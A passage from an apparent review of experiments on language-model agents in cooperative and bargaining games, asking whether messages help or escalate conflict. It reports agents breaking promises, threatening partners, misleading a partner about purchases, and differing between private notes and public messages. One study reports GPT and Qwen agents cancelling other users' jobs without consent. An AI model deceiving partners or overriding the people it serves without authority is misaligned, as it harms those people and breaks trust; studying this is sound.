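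In the study's main result, cooperation rose from 59% without messages to 92% with public ones. The study counts any contribution above zero as cooperation, so an agent that gives one token scores the same as one that gives 20. By that measure, Claude cooperated 100% of the time with or without messages, although public messages doubled the amount it gave. The amount contributed is a more informative measure, and it also rose for every model with public messages.

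The cooperation rate averaged 70% with only private messages. Seyedin and colleagues argue that private messages encourage side deals and promises that nobody can enforce, while public messages create a norm for the whole group.

The payoffs suggest another reason. A private message reaches only one other agent. If two agents agree to contribute a token each and both do, each gets back only 0.64 tokens. With three agents, each would get back 0.96, which is still a loss. An agreement benefits its members only if at least four of the five agents join, and it's much easier to propose such an agreement in public.

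Gemini cooperated 55.5% of the time without messages and 31.5% with private messages, but the private messages may not have caused the drop. In another part of the study, Gemini cooperated 96% of the time under the same no-message conditions, so its rate without messages varied between experiments by more than the size of the drop. The study also ran few games and gave no estimates of variance.

Qwen broke 33.5% of the promises it made in public. Private bargains were less reliable. In experiments that added an elected manager who could reward and punish the others, agents privately offered each other votes in exchange for rewards, but both sides kept only 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace. Threats were rare. Only Claude privately warned others of punishment, 13 times across all the experiments, and always while campaigning to be manager.

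Madmoun and Lahlou tested messages in a four-agent public-goods game where any player could spend one token to punish another by taking three. With a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184 tokens to 128. They attribute the fall to agents that signalled cooperation becoming targets for exploitation and punishment. Earnings of 128 would be very poor, since each agent would have earned 200 over ten rounds if no agent had contributed or punished.

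The earnings with and without messages may not be comparable, so they may be weaker evidence that talk can do harm than they appear. When the multiplier was 4, agents that could send messages contributed everything and earned 480 tokens each, which the paper describes as optimal. Full contributions would have earned them 800 tokens over ten rounds, but exactly 480 over six. If the games with messages lasted only six rounds, messages raised earnings per round at the lower multiplier from 18.4 tokens to 21.3.

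### Agents told to be selfish

The agents described so far were trying to earn points for themselves. *When Numbers Start Talking* instead gave each agent a "cooperative" or "selfish" personality and didn't tell it the other agent's personality. The study covered 26,880 games between copies of GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3. The agents played the same four types of game as Lorè's agents, either once or for ten rounds.

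Some pairs wrote to each other in English, while others could send only ten numbers with no agreed meaning. The experimenters also tested silence, numbers the agents were asked to make up at random, and random numbers from a computer program.

Messages in English raised cooperation for some models and lowered it for others. In single-round Prisoner's Dilemmas between two selfish GPT-4o agents, cooperation was 0% in silence and 14% with English messages. Two selfish DeepSeek agents cooperated 33% of the time with English messages, compared with an average of 74% across the other conditions, which included silence. Two selfish Claude Haiku agents cooperated 53% of the time when they exchanged numbers but only 2% when they wrote in English.

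DeepSeek's result comes closest in these games to showing messages making opponents less cooperative. But the agents had nothing to retaliate against yet, and a selfish agent does better by defecting in a single round anyway. The puzzle is why supposedly selfish agents cooperated so often without English messages. Perhaps DeepSeek largely ignored its assigned personality until it had to write in character. The instruction for English messages told agents to stay in character and be convincing, while silent agents got no such reminder.

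The reminder can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek remained cooperative when agents were told to communicate in numbers, even though they also had to stay in character. Putting selfish intentions into words may matter more. Researchers could test this by having agents write messages that nobody receives. If cooperation still fell, the act of writing would be the cause.

Messages can also lower cooperation by accurately warning an agent that its partner will defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, silent pairs of one cooperative and one selfish GPT-4o agent cooperated 49% of the time, about the rate expected if both followed their personalities. With numerical messages, the rate fell to 34%. If the selfish agent always defected, the cooperative one must have defected about a third of the time. Defecting against a partner that will defect is sensible because it cuts the agent's own penalty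 from 5 to 3.

The numbers did carry some information. In the Stag Hunt, the most common exchange in these mixed pairs was a row of 4s from the cooperative agent and a row of 3s from the selfish one. Four is the payoff for hunting the stag together, and three is the payoff for defecting alone. The cooperative agent then hunted the stag in nine of those 18 games and defected in the rest.

Across all models and games, agents' choices depended measurably on the values of the numbers they received from each other in 21 of 60 testable cases, compared with 0 of 53 for random numbers from the computer program. The presence of random numbers could still affect choices, however, and cut cooperation between two cooperative Mistral agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma from about 95% to 59%.

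The effects of language were no more uniform after ten rounds of play. In the last round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mixed GPT-4o pairs cooperated 53% of the time with English messages and 19% with numbers. Two selfish DeepSeek agents cooperated 18% of the time with English and 96% with numbers. The agents knew which round was last, and the prompt said that only the final round's penalty would count. These conditions remove much of the usual reason to cooperate in a repeated game, so the results provide little evidence about promises between agents that expect to interact for a long time.

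*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, an earlier study by many of the same researchers, used the same two personalities. It compared GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese over 4,320 Prisoner's Dilemma games. The paper says at one point that communication consistently improved coordination in this game, but its detailed results are mixed. Messages reduced Llama's penalties in Arabic and in most of the English games but increased them in Vietnamese. GPT-4o did slightly worse with messages in all three languages.

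Messages helped Llama agents mainly by making their cooperation hold up better over the ten rounds of a repeated game. Without messages, the agents defected more after the first round.

### Two good agreements to choose from

The earlier study also included more than 1,400 games of the Battle of the Sexes, the standard name for the problem of the couple choosing between an opera and a prize fight. The payoffs were:

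| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose A** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Choose B** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Like the couple, both agents can sincerely announce their own favourite and still not agree, which loses them many points. In the equilibrium where both agents randomise, each picks its own favourite with probability 10/17. They match only 48% of the time and average 4.1 points each. If both agents always chose A, one would get 10 and the other 7, so even the agent that gave way would do much better than by randomising. Taking turns would give both an average of 8.5.

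In repeated games, GPT-4o pairs without messages went from almost never matching to matching moderately often. Pairs with messages improved only slightly and ended up less coordinated than the silent pairs. Llama pairs improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them. Total rewards varied a lot by language, and for Llama in Vietnamese they were as high or higher with messages. The confidence intervals were wide, so the safest conclusion is that messages brought no consistent benefit.

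Silent agents can use the record of past rounds to repeat their choices once they happen to match, whereas a new round of messages gives each a chance to argue for its favourite again. The study didn't test this explanation, but some models can coordinate without talking. In the silent games in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly by the last round, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

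Experiments with people suggest that messages help less when players don't share a favourite outcome. Agranov (2024), in *Communication in stag hunt games*, varied how evenly players shared the gains in games like the Stag Hunt. Communication improved efficiency when both players gained from the best outcome but helped little otherwise, whether one player or both announced their plans. The Battle of the Sexes has no outcome that both players like best, so messages may fail even between agents that are honest and not especially competitive.

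### Defecting together

Agents can also coordinate on a bad outcome. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication in which the agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which badly reduced their total rewards. Anthropic doesn't report how many games it ran or compare them with games without messages, so the example shows only that agents can still all defect when they can communicate.

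Anthropic attributes the behavior to conformity, because agents that use the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. Nothing in its description suggests that the agents provoked each other. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a code branch. Similarly, when both of Lorè's silent Qwen agents alternated perfectly in a Harmony game, they did so in step 73% of the time, cooperating together in one round and defecting together in the next.

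Similarity between models can also help them cooperate. In the Stag Hunts without messages, groups of two same-family pairs cooperated 52.2% of the time, while groups of four different models never did.

Mixing models can also restrain a defector, at least if the rest of the group is cooperative. Seyedin and colleagues put one Qwen agent with four Claude agents, with both public and private messages and no manager. The group cooperated 99.5% of the time, and Qwen's contributions stayed near the maximum for all 20 rounds. But in every mixed group with both Qwen and Grok, both models' contributions fell towards zero by the last round, even though all the agents could still talk.

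## Talking before dividing shared resources

In the games so far, an agent chose among a few actions and could do little more in a message than name one. Agents that divide a shared pool have more to discuss, because each has to learn what the other needs before it can tell whether they are in conflict. The purchasing experiment by Yao and colleagues tests such agents with and without messages, at three levels of conflict.

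### Private projects and a common pool

Two agents buy materials from a shared pool that holds, for example, 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Each agent has $18 and can buy at most two kinds of material. A unit of wood costs $1, stone $1.50 and gold $3. Agents earn points only by completing projects, so unspent money is worth nothing. Each agent has three projects and doesn't know the other agent's projects. One project might need 1 stone and 5 wood and be worth 9 points, and an agent can complete it more than once.

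A game lasts four rounds. In each round, the agents first send up to five messages each. They also write private notes. They then submit their purchases separately. If together they order more of any material than the pool holds, both get nothing. Otherwise, each earns points for the projects it completed. Each agent then sees the other's purchases but not its points.

The compatibility ratio is *M*/*C*, where *M* is the most points the two agents can earn together and *C* is the sum of what each could earn with the whole pool to itself. Suppose one agent's only project needs 6 stone, the other's needs 5 gold, and each project is worth 10 points. Each agent could earn 10 points alone, so *C* is 20. They can complete both projects, so *M* is also 20 and the ratio is 1.0.

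Now suppose both projects need 6 stone. The pool holds only 10, so one project has to wait. *M* falls to 10 and the ratio to 0.5. The ratio can't go lower when both agents could earn the same alone, because one of them can always carry out its best plan while the other buys nothing.

If both agents buy 6 stone, they overdraw the pool. If they split the stone equally, neither has enough to finish. They do best if one steps aside, and over several rounds they could take turns.

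Agents can also clash at a ratio of 1.0. Suppose one agent needs 6 stone, while the other can earn its 10 points from either 6 stone or 5 gold, but not both. Each can get 10 points if the second agent chooses gold, but without messages it may choose stone, and they will then overdraw the pool.

### Talk compared with silence

Yao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and the other two. They set the ratio at about 0.5, 0.8 or 1.0, and varied whether the projects changed between rounds and whether one agent lost its memory after each round. They ran 720 games, or 2,880 rounds. Every model could find the best joint plan when it saw both sets of projects, so the problems were not too hard for a single agent.

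As the four-cell test above showed, messages raised joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2% under the strongest conflict, a gain 14.8 points larger than when goals were compatible. That counts against the escalation hypothesis, and the pattern held for each model:

| Model, paired with itself | Gain from talk, conflicting goals | Gain from talk, compatible goals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 47 points | 23 points |
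| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52 points | 47 points |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 37 points | 21 points |

Messages helped somewhat less as conflict increased, relative to the room for improvement. They closed 70% of the gap to full efficiency when goals were compatible, 65% at the middle ratio of 0.8, and 55% under the strongest conflict. On this evidence, talk is far from harmful even when goals conflict.

Most of the gain came from avoiding overdraws. Under the strongest conflict, silent pairs overdrew the pool in 78.2% of rounds and talking pairs in 30.5%. In rounds without an overdraw, silent pairs earned about 83% of the maximum and talking pairs about 91%. If messages had reduced overdraws this much and changed nothing else, efficiency would still have risen to about 57%.

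Messages are unusually useful in this game because without them an agent knows nothing about its partner's projects, and ordering one unit too many wipes out the whole round. They would probably help less in a game where overlapping claims lowered scores by only a few points.

Pairs that talked still came into conflict. Across all pairings, they overdrew the pool in 24.7% of rounds at a ratio of 0.5 and in 6.9% at a ratio of 1.0.

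### Why talking pairs still failed

Yao and colleagues describe four ways pairs fell short. The first is a lack of shared history. When one agent's memory was wiped after each round, GPT-5 Mini pairs reached the best joint result 6.3 percentage points less often, and Qwen pairs 7.7 percentage points less often. Claude pairs did slightly better with the wipes, perhaps because they tended to use all their messages instead of settling early.

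Memory can also worsen agents' results, because they stick to early plans. Yao and colleagues found 339 rounds in which a pair had avoided an overdraw but could have done better by changing its purchases. In 29.2% of them, the agents bought the same things again. This was more common when goals were compatible (46.0%) than under the strongest conflict (28.3%), so it looks more like complacency than stubborn bargaining. Agents almost never repeated an order that had just caused an overdraw.

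Agents also fell back on equal splits, asking for identical amounts of a material in 12.5% of rounds and missing the best result in about half of those. Taking turns would often have been fair and more profitable, but the agent with the higher reward changed from one round to the next only 16.3% of the time. Agents alternated through all four rounds in only 2.2% of games.

Agents also broke their agreements. A language model that judged the transcripts found a broken commitment in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of overdrawn ones.

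A published transcript suggests that this isn't ordinary cheating. One agent proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave 8 stone and 2 wood for its partner. The partner accepted the split, which would have earned each of them 9 points, for a total of 18 out of a possible 19. The first agent then recalculated its purchase, found that 10 wood would let it run its project twice for 18 points, and ordered all 10. Its partner had ordered the agreed 2, so together they exceeded the wood available and both got nothing.

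An agent that remembered the agreement and meant to cheat would have known that this order was bound to fail. The agent's private notes recalled roughly how much stone its partner would take but overlooked the wood. In another transcript, an agent that had agreed to take 6 stone announced that it would take all 10, after its partner had already committed to buying 4. This was greedy, but it could only have worked if the partner broke its word. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully separated such lapses from rational defection.

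### How often the agents threatened each other

The judge tagged threatening language in 68 of the 2,880 rounds, or 2.4%. In one example, an agent warned that it would buy the entire supply of a material unless its partner committed to taking only 4 units, and the partner agreed.

Threats were more common in overdrawn rounds (4.2%) than in rounds with the best joint result (1.5%). But only about 19 of roughly 450 overdrawn rounds contained threats, so threats can't explain most of the failures. The count is also fairly uncertain. In the 40 rounds that both people and the judge labelled, people found threats in two and the judge found them in three.

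Agents gave in much more often than they threatened. In 32.6% of rounds, the judge found that an agent had settled for a clearly worse plan to avoid a clash or because its partner had pressed it. This happened in most of the rounds that avoided an overdraw but missed the best result. More persistence might have helped these pairs, which fits Pruitt's defence of moderate contention.

One excerpt does resemble a conflict spiral. An agent said it would focus on silicon but bought fibre, and its partner wrote in its private notes, "They lied to me!" In the next round, the partner hinted that it would buy fibre and then ordered 9 silicon. The first agent ordered 5, which brought the total to 14 from a pool of 10. Messages contributed to this failure, because without them the first agent could not have misled its partner about what it would buy.

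Spirals in which one overdraw provokes another can't have been common, because pairs did about as well after an overdraw as they did overall. They earned points in 83.3% of the rounds that followed an overdraw, and they avoided overdrawing in 84.3% of all rounds.

### When each agent knows what the other needs

Yao and colleagues gave Qwen and GPT-5 Mini a full list of both agents' projects before they talked, to test how much of the trouble came from missing information. Over 120 games, overdraws fell from 12.3% to 8.1% of rounds and joint efficiency rose from 79.6% to 85.3%. Harmful equal splits almost disappeared. But the agents reached the best joint result no more often than without the list, and they stuck to inferior plans twice as often.

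The information did not make them more reliable either. The judge found unresolved misunderstandings about the task in 37.5% of rounds without the list and 1.0% with it, but broken commitments fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. The researchers describe this as a demanding test because they had chosen the weakest mixed pair under strong conflict. In their figures, however, the pair of Qwen and Claude was weaker, with 63.8% efficiency compared with 74.0% for the chosen pair.

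Two instructions were also tested on Qwen and Claude under the strongest conflict, in 20 games. Telling the agents to start by sharing their project details cut overdraws from 28.7% to 17.5%. Telling them to think about the other side's goals lowered the rate of best joint results from 20.7% to 16.3%. The sample is small, but the results suggest that agents gain more from exchanging information than from guessing at each other's goals.

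### Mixed pairs

Pairs of different models handled conflict better than pairs of copies. At a ratio of 0.5, efficiency averaged 72.5% for mixed pairs and 62.9% for copies. The best pair was Claude with GPT-5 Mini at 79.8%, well above what either model achieved with a copy of itself. When goals were compatible, the average advantage of mixed pairs shrank to about 3 points.

Under the strongest conflict, mixed pairs overdrew the pool in 19% of rounds, compared with 30.5% for pairs of copies, though they reached the best joint result slightly less often. Copies may clash more because they tend to want the same material at the same moment, or to make the same mistake about who takes what. Only pairs of copies played without talking, so it is unknown whether mixed pairs would also have clashed less in silence.

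### What the comparison can't settle

The silent control had only 192 rounds at each level of conflict, compared with 480 for the same pairs of copies with messages. That is enough to establish a gain of 45 points. The 14.8-point difference between the two gains is less certain, although it has the same sign in all three models.

The talking agents also had more chances to think, because they wrote private notes with every message. Some of the gain may have come from those notes. A better control would give silent agents the same number of turns to write notes before they buy.

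A larger limitation is that the agents had no instructions to beat each other. The prompt told each agent to maximise its own total reward over all rounds (*w* = 0). Some of the wording did suggest rivalry. The round results used the word "opponent" for the other agent, and a sample response in the prompt included the private thought "I should bluff". But the agents couldn't see each other's earnings, so an agent that wanted to win couldn't easily have told whether it was ahead.

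A wish to win would change how the agents play. In the example where both agents need 6 stone, an agent that steps aside earns 0 and its partner earns 10, so stepping aside is worth −10*w*. Buying the stone anyway overdraws the pool and is worth 0. With *w* = 0, the agent loses nothing in that round by stepping aside, and it may get its turn in the next. With any positive *w*, it would rather overdraw the pool than let its partner score, so a threat to hurt its partner this way becomes believable.

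Agents may be more cooperative than their instructions imply. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, told agents to maximise their own earnings over several rounds and mentioned that the games were not zero-sum. The agents instead tried to maximise the group's total earnings. If the agents in the purchasing game did something similar, their interests conflicted less than their payoffs suggest.

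*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) offers a way to separate the two kinds of conflict. It uses Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players discuss how to divide a set of items and get nothing if their final claims are incompatible. The researchers kept the items and the dialogue but changed the objective to make the game fully cooperative, partly competitive or zero-sum. These versions correspond to *w* values of −1, 0 and 1 in the formula above. Adding a control without messages to each version would test whether messages start to do harm as agents become more competitive.

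Telling agents to be greedy can reduce or increase agreement. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on negotiations between six parties. When every party was told to be greedy, the parties reached fewer deals. They also reached fewer when only the first party was greedy, since it could veto any deal and made the final proposal. But when only an environmental group was greedy, deals supported by at least five parties rose from 55% to 80% with GPT-4o mini and from 85% to 95% with Qwen2.5-72B, possibly because the other parties conceded earlier. All of these agents could talk, so the results do not show how messages affect greedy agents.

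### How much talk it takes

Yao and colleagues argue that their game needs at least three messages. One agent describes its projects, the other proposes a division, and the first confirms it. Bargaining over who concedes can take more messages.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) found a similar threshold in a different contest over resources. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five grab the fork on their left at the same time, no one can eat. Silent copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck in 90.0% of games. One exchange of messages before each move reduced this only to 86.7%, but none of the 20 games with three exchanges got stuck. With a single exchange, all the agents announce their plans at once and can't adjust them to what they have just read. An experiment that allows only one message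 could therefore make communication look ineffective when the agents just needed more exchanges.

Messages also helped agents conserve a shared resource. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 agents pick apples alongside a program that picked without restraint. A tree died if someone took its last apple. The agents left more apples and trees when they could write to each other.

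### One agent per user

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied a more practical version of the problem, in which each agent works for a different person. They compared a single agent that served everyone with teams of separate agents. Some teams could exchange messages, and those that couldn't served as a control.

In one task, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget overnight. In one scenario, four users together wanted 288 million tokens of model output from a budget of 100 million. One needed results for an executive review on Monday, while another said Friday would be fine. A sensible compromise was available, but each agent initially knew only its own user's request.

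With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, the talking team 30% and the silent team 7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%. Messages helped in both cases but recovered less than half of the value lost by splitting the work.

The larger teams failed mainly because agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times a night on average, while Opus 5 never did. Nights with such cuts usually produced more total value, presumably because some jobs had to be cut. An unfriendly act can therefore raise total value even though it leaves the person whose job was cut worse off.

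In another task, agents arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had made a specific request. The request reached the booking agent in 94–99% of cases, but the agent read it before booking in only 47–67%, so counting messages sent would have overstated how much the agents communicated. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the booking until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73.1% of these cases succeeded, compared with 45.5% when rerun without the rule.

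A clear order of priority also worked well. Four agents each had to get a software fix approved before a deadline, but there wasn't enough time to approve all four. Opus 5 teams that could talk achieved 81% of the best possible value. When the agents also knew which fixes mattered most, they averaged about 96%, although this version had only five runs per scenario. Farrell and Rabin's point that a rigid custom can work better than discussion seems to hold here.

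The exception to the benefits of talk was a fully booked clinic, where agents had to move routine appointments to fit in urgent patients. Opus 5 teams succeeded with 81.0% of urgent patients in silence and 69.5% with messages. Qwen3.8-max also did better in silence, by 4.4 points, but GPT-5.6-terra did 3.2 points worse. The silent agents could still read shared patient notes and the calendar, so they weren't entirely cut off from each other.

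In the Opus 5 result, messages did make things worse, but hostility doesn't seem to be the reason. These agents needed to press their own patients' claims harder. When the talking teams failed an urgent patient, they had usually booked a later day instead of moving someone's routine appointment. Instructions to check the day's routine bookings, act on information from relatives and book the patient before messaging anyone raised success from 70.5% to 95.3%.

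## How demands rise or fall from one message to the next

In the purchasing game, agents talked first and then ordered without seeing each other's orders, so researchers could not observe demands rising in response to messages. In the road game by Zhou and colleagues, each agent states a number with every message, which lets researchers track how demands change from one message to the next.

### Claims on a shared road

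In each round, an agent writes a private note and a private bid, the share of the road it is aiming for. It also writes a public message and a public bid, which the other agent sees. The agent that moves second reads the first agent's public bid before making its own. Neither agent can accept or reject an offer. Only the public bids count towards a deal, and any road they leave unclaimed goes to nobody.

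The researchers combined 45 traffic conditions with four sets of instructions, ran each combination with and without background facts about traffic, and repeated everything three times. Of the resulting 1,080 negotiations, 69.4% ended in a deal. Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Sharing the Road*, show how much this depended on the instructions:

| Instructions | Deals, with traffic facts | Deals, without |
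|---|---|---|
| Both sides aggressive | 31.9% | 29.6% |
| Only the human-driven side fair | 54.8% | 70.4% |
| Only the self-driving side fair | 83.7% | 85.9% |
| Both sides fair | 99.3% | 100% |

All but one of the 330 breakdowns involved at least one aggressive agent. On a literal reading of their instructions, the aggressive agents wanted the most road for their own side (*w* = 0) and were not told to beat the other side.

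The traffic facts made deals rarer when only the human-driven side was fair. One of them was that human drivers react more slowly and need more space. This gave the fair agent a better argument for not giving way, and the transcripts suggest that the agent used it to justify a larger claim. In the purchasing game, by contrast, agents did better when they shared facts about their projects.

The gap between the two middle rows may come partly from prompt wording. When only the human-driven side was fair, the prompt told the self-driving side to take as much road as possible "even if this harms" human drivers. The aggressive agents in the other conditions got a milder prompt that mentioned only reducing the other side's share.

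### Six attitudes

Zhou and colleagues sorted the messages by their attitude to the other side:

| Label | What the message does |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Accepts that the other side has a valid point or need |
| Evidence | Justifies the sender's own claim with facts or reasons |
| Ignore | Passes over the other side's point and carries on |
| Dismiss | Calls the other side's position wrong or unreasonable |
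| Push | Tries to make the other side change its claim |
| Threat | Warns that the sender will make things worse unless the other side gives way |

Each message gets one label. If it contains several of the hostile attitudes, Threat takes priority over Push, and Push over Dismiss. "Lower your claim, or we will raise ours further" counts as a Threat, but an angry tone or a remark that the talks may fail is not enough.

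Every breakdown and 2.7% of deals contained an escalation, in which one agent sent a Push or Dismiss message and the other responded by raising its public bid. A friendly exchange, in which one agent sent an Evidence or Acknowledge message and the other replied with Acknowledge, occurred in 49.5% of deals and 19.7% of breakdowns.

Negotiations that ended in a deal differed from those that failed more in what the agents bid than in what they said. After a Push, the other agent pushed back 43% of the time in negotiations that ended in a deal and 42% of the time in those that failed. But it lowered its bid 52% of the time in the negotiations that ended in a deal and only 24% of the time in those that failed.

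### One deal and one deadlock

Two of the published transcripts show how demands change from one message to the next. In the negotiation that ended in a deal, both agents had instructions to be fair, and the traffic densities were 0.6 for self-driving cars and 0.3 for human drivers. In the one that ended in deadlock, both agents were aggressive, and the densities were 0.7 and 0.2.

| Round | Deal: self-driving | Deal: human-driven | Deal: total | Deadlock: self-driving | Deadlock: human-driven | Deadlock: total |
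|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.375 | 1.05 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| 4 | | | | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.15 |
| 5 | | | | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.15 |

The agents that reached a deal each gave up 2.5% of the road per round until their claims no longer overlapped, though they didn't especially trust each other. The human-driven side privately called its partner's position unreasonable, and the self-driving side suspected that the other's concessions were a tactic.

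In the deadlock, the self-driving agent conceded 5% of the road every round and the human-driven agent raised its claim by the same amount. The human-driven agent read the concessions as hostile. In round four, it called the latest one a stalling tactic and wrote privately, "The time for polite compromise is over." This seems to fit Krauss and Morsella's point that a friendly gesture from an opponent counts for little.

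The agent that raised its claims ended up worse off. The self-driving side moved first, so in the last round the human-driven side had already seen its claim of 0.65 and could have reached a deal by claiming 0.35. It claimed 0.50 instead, and the fallback rule gave it two ninths of the road (22%). The self-driving side got 78%, more than it had asked for. The human-driven side wrote in its private note that settling for 0.50 would avoid the worst fallback outcome, but no claim above 0.35 could do that, so at least part of this deadlock came from misunderstanding the rules.

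Another breakdown looks more like a conflict spiral. The combined claims rose from 1.05 to 1.13, 1.15, 1.30 and 1.42, while the messages shifted from mostly constructive to Dismiss, Push and, by the end, Threat.

### What a breakdown costs

A breakdown in this game is fairly mild because both sides still get a share of the road. With densities of 0.6 and 0.3, the fallback rule gives the self-driving side 0.6/0.9, or two thirds of the road, and the human-driven side one third. Four rounds of delay multiply both by 0.9⁴, or 0.656, so the shares are worth 0.437 and 0.219.

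A deal in the last round loses just as much to delay as refusing does. A deal that gave the self-driving side 60% of the road would be worth 0.60 × 0.656, or 0.394, to that side, while refusing would be worth 0.437. Refusing is likewise better than accepting any last-round offer below an agent's density share. Since the two shares can't add up to more than 1, a deal that gives one side more than its density share must give the other less, so at least one side can always refuse in the last round without losing anything.

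Both sides can gain by settling early. In the first round, the self-driving side gains from any share of the road above 43.7% and the human-driven side from any share above 21.9%, which leaves 34.4% to bargain over. That amount falls to 27.1% in the second round, 19% in the third, 10% in the fourth and nothing in the fifth, so the mixed-motive game becomes one of almost pure conflict.

A breakdown thus has a joint efficiency of 65.6%, the same as a last-round deal that uses the whole road. An agent that raises its claim late gives up very little, so the raise isn't good evidence that hostile messages make agents act against their own interests. The agents lose more by failing to settle in earlier rounds, when both could have gained from a deal.

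Deals could be wasteful too. When both agents were fair and had the traffic facts, 36 of their 134 deals left at least a fifth of the road unclaimed. Deals between two aggressive agents with the same facts used 96% of the road on average. Including breakdowns, those aggressive pairs earned roughly 75% of the maximum, even though they reached a deal only 32% of the time.

### Whether hostile messages caused the breakdowns

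The escalation pattern appeared in 100% of breakdowns and 2.7% of deals, but the gap is smaller among negotiations that went past the first round, the only ones that could show the pattern. The experiment produced 4,958 turns, or 2,479 rounds. The 330 breakdowns lasted five rounds each, or 1,650 in total, which leaves 829 rounds for the 750 deals. Since every deal took at least one round, at most 79 went past the first. The pattern appeared in 20 deals, which is at least 25% of those that went past the first round.

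At least 81% of the negotiations that went past the first round broke down. The opening claims therefore determined most outcomes before either agent could escalate.

Finding the pattern in every breakdown is also less striking than it seems, because each breakdown includes eight bids that could be raises. In failed negotiations, agents raised their bids after 67% of Push messages and 71% of Dismiss messages. At those rates, four hostile messages would produce at least one raise about 99% of the time if responses were independent. The measure treats a single small raise the same as a spiral, and it counts the deadlock above even though the total claim never grew.

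Hostile messages may still have made agents raise their bids, but the aggressive instructions could also explain the increase, because there was no control in which agents bid without messaging.

The experiment also used one fairly small model both to play the two sides and to label their messages. If that model tends to misread a certain kind of sentence as pressure, it may do so both when bargaining and when labeling. The researchers acknowledge that automatic labels are uncertain, particularly for rare attitudes.

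The researchers could easily run a silent version, in which the agents keep their private notes but exchange only bids, and compare how often claims rise with and without messages. Bids alone can still provoke the other agent, so this would isolate the effect of the words. The researchers could also replay a negotiation up to a single message, replace a pushy text with a factual one while keeping the bid the same, and see whether the reply changes. Lorè and colleagues edited recorded Prisoner's Dilemma games in a similar way.

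### What the agents kept private

An agent's private note and public message had the same attitude label in only 44.5% of turns. When the note was labelled Evidence, the message was also labelled Evidence 82.2% of the time. When the note was dismissive, the message was a Push 40.2% of the time and a Dismiss 35.1% of the time. When the note was a Push, the message offered only facts and reasons 13.6% of the time.

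The labelling rules probably explain some of what looks like widespread concealment. A private note counts as a Push only if the agent states outright that it wants the other side to change. An agent might privately call a claim unreasonable, resolve to stand firm, and then publicly ask the other side to lower it. The note would be labelled a Dismiss and the message a Push, although the agent had hidden nothing.

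The bids suggest less deception than the labels do. Zhou and colleagues compared private and public bids for five common combinations in which the labels differed. The two bids were identical in 52% to 89% of these turns, and the public bid was higher in no more than 8.6%. The agents rarely claimed more than their private target, though under the standard theory of cheap talk one would expect a bargainer to exaggerate what it wants.

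When an agent's public bid differed from its private one, it was usually lower. Lower public bids were most common when the agent dismissed the other side privately but acknowledged its concerns in public. In 39.5% of those turns the agent made a real concession by bidding less in public than in private, and in another 51.9% it only softened its words.

A private note is still just text that the model produces when asked for one. It may not reveal what determined the bid.

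### Warm and dominant negotiators

Haggling over a price raises the same question about tone, and failure usually has worse consequences. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents, all using GPT-4o-mini, held 180,098 negotiations over a rental contract, an employment contract, and the prices of a table and a chair.

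Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests). An agent could score high on both. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the instructions, and those ratings largely matched the model's.

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. But when they reached a deal in the contract negotiations, they earned fewer points from it than colder agents did. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal. Vaccaro and colleagues describe dominant agents as more prone to impasse, but report no significant effect of dominance on any outcome except the value an agent claimed.

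The payoffs help explain why warmth was so valuable. An agent that failed to agree on a price earned nothing, and one that failed to agree on a contract got 500 points out of a possible 3,500. Between 25% and 37% of negotiations failed, depending on the exercise, so an agent could gain a lot by keeping the other side negotiating. The same friendliness would gain an agent nothing in the last round of the road game.

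GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two contrasting entries. An agent called "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to earn much. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well for itself and its counterparts.

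"The Art of the Deal" is closer to a competitive orientation than the aggressive road agents are, but its negotiations failed differently, because the other agents left instead of raising their own demands. Being able to leave may prevent a conflict spiral, though leaving means losing the deal. The road agents could not leave and had to keep making claims for five rounds.

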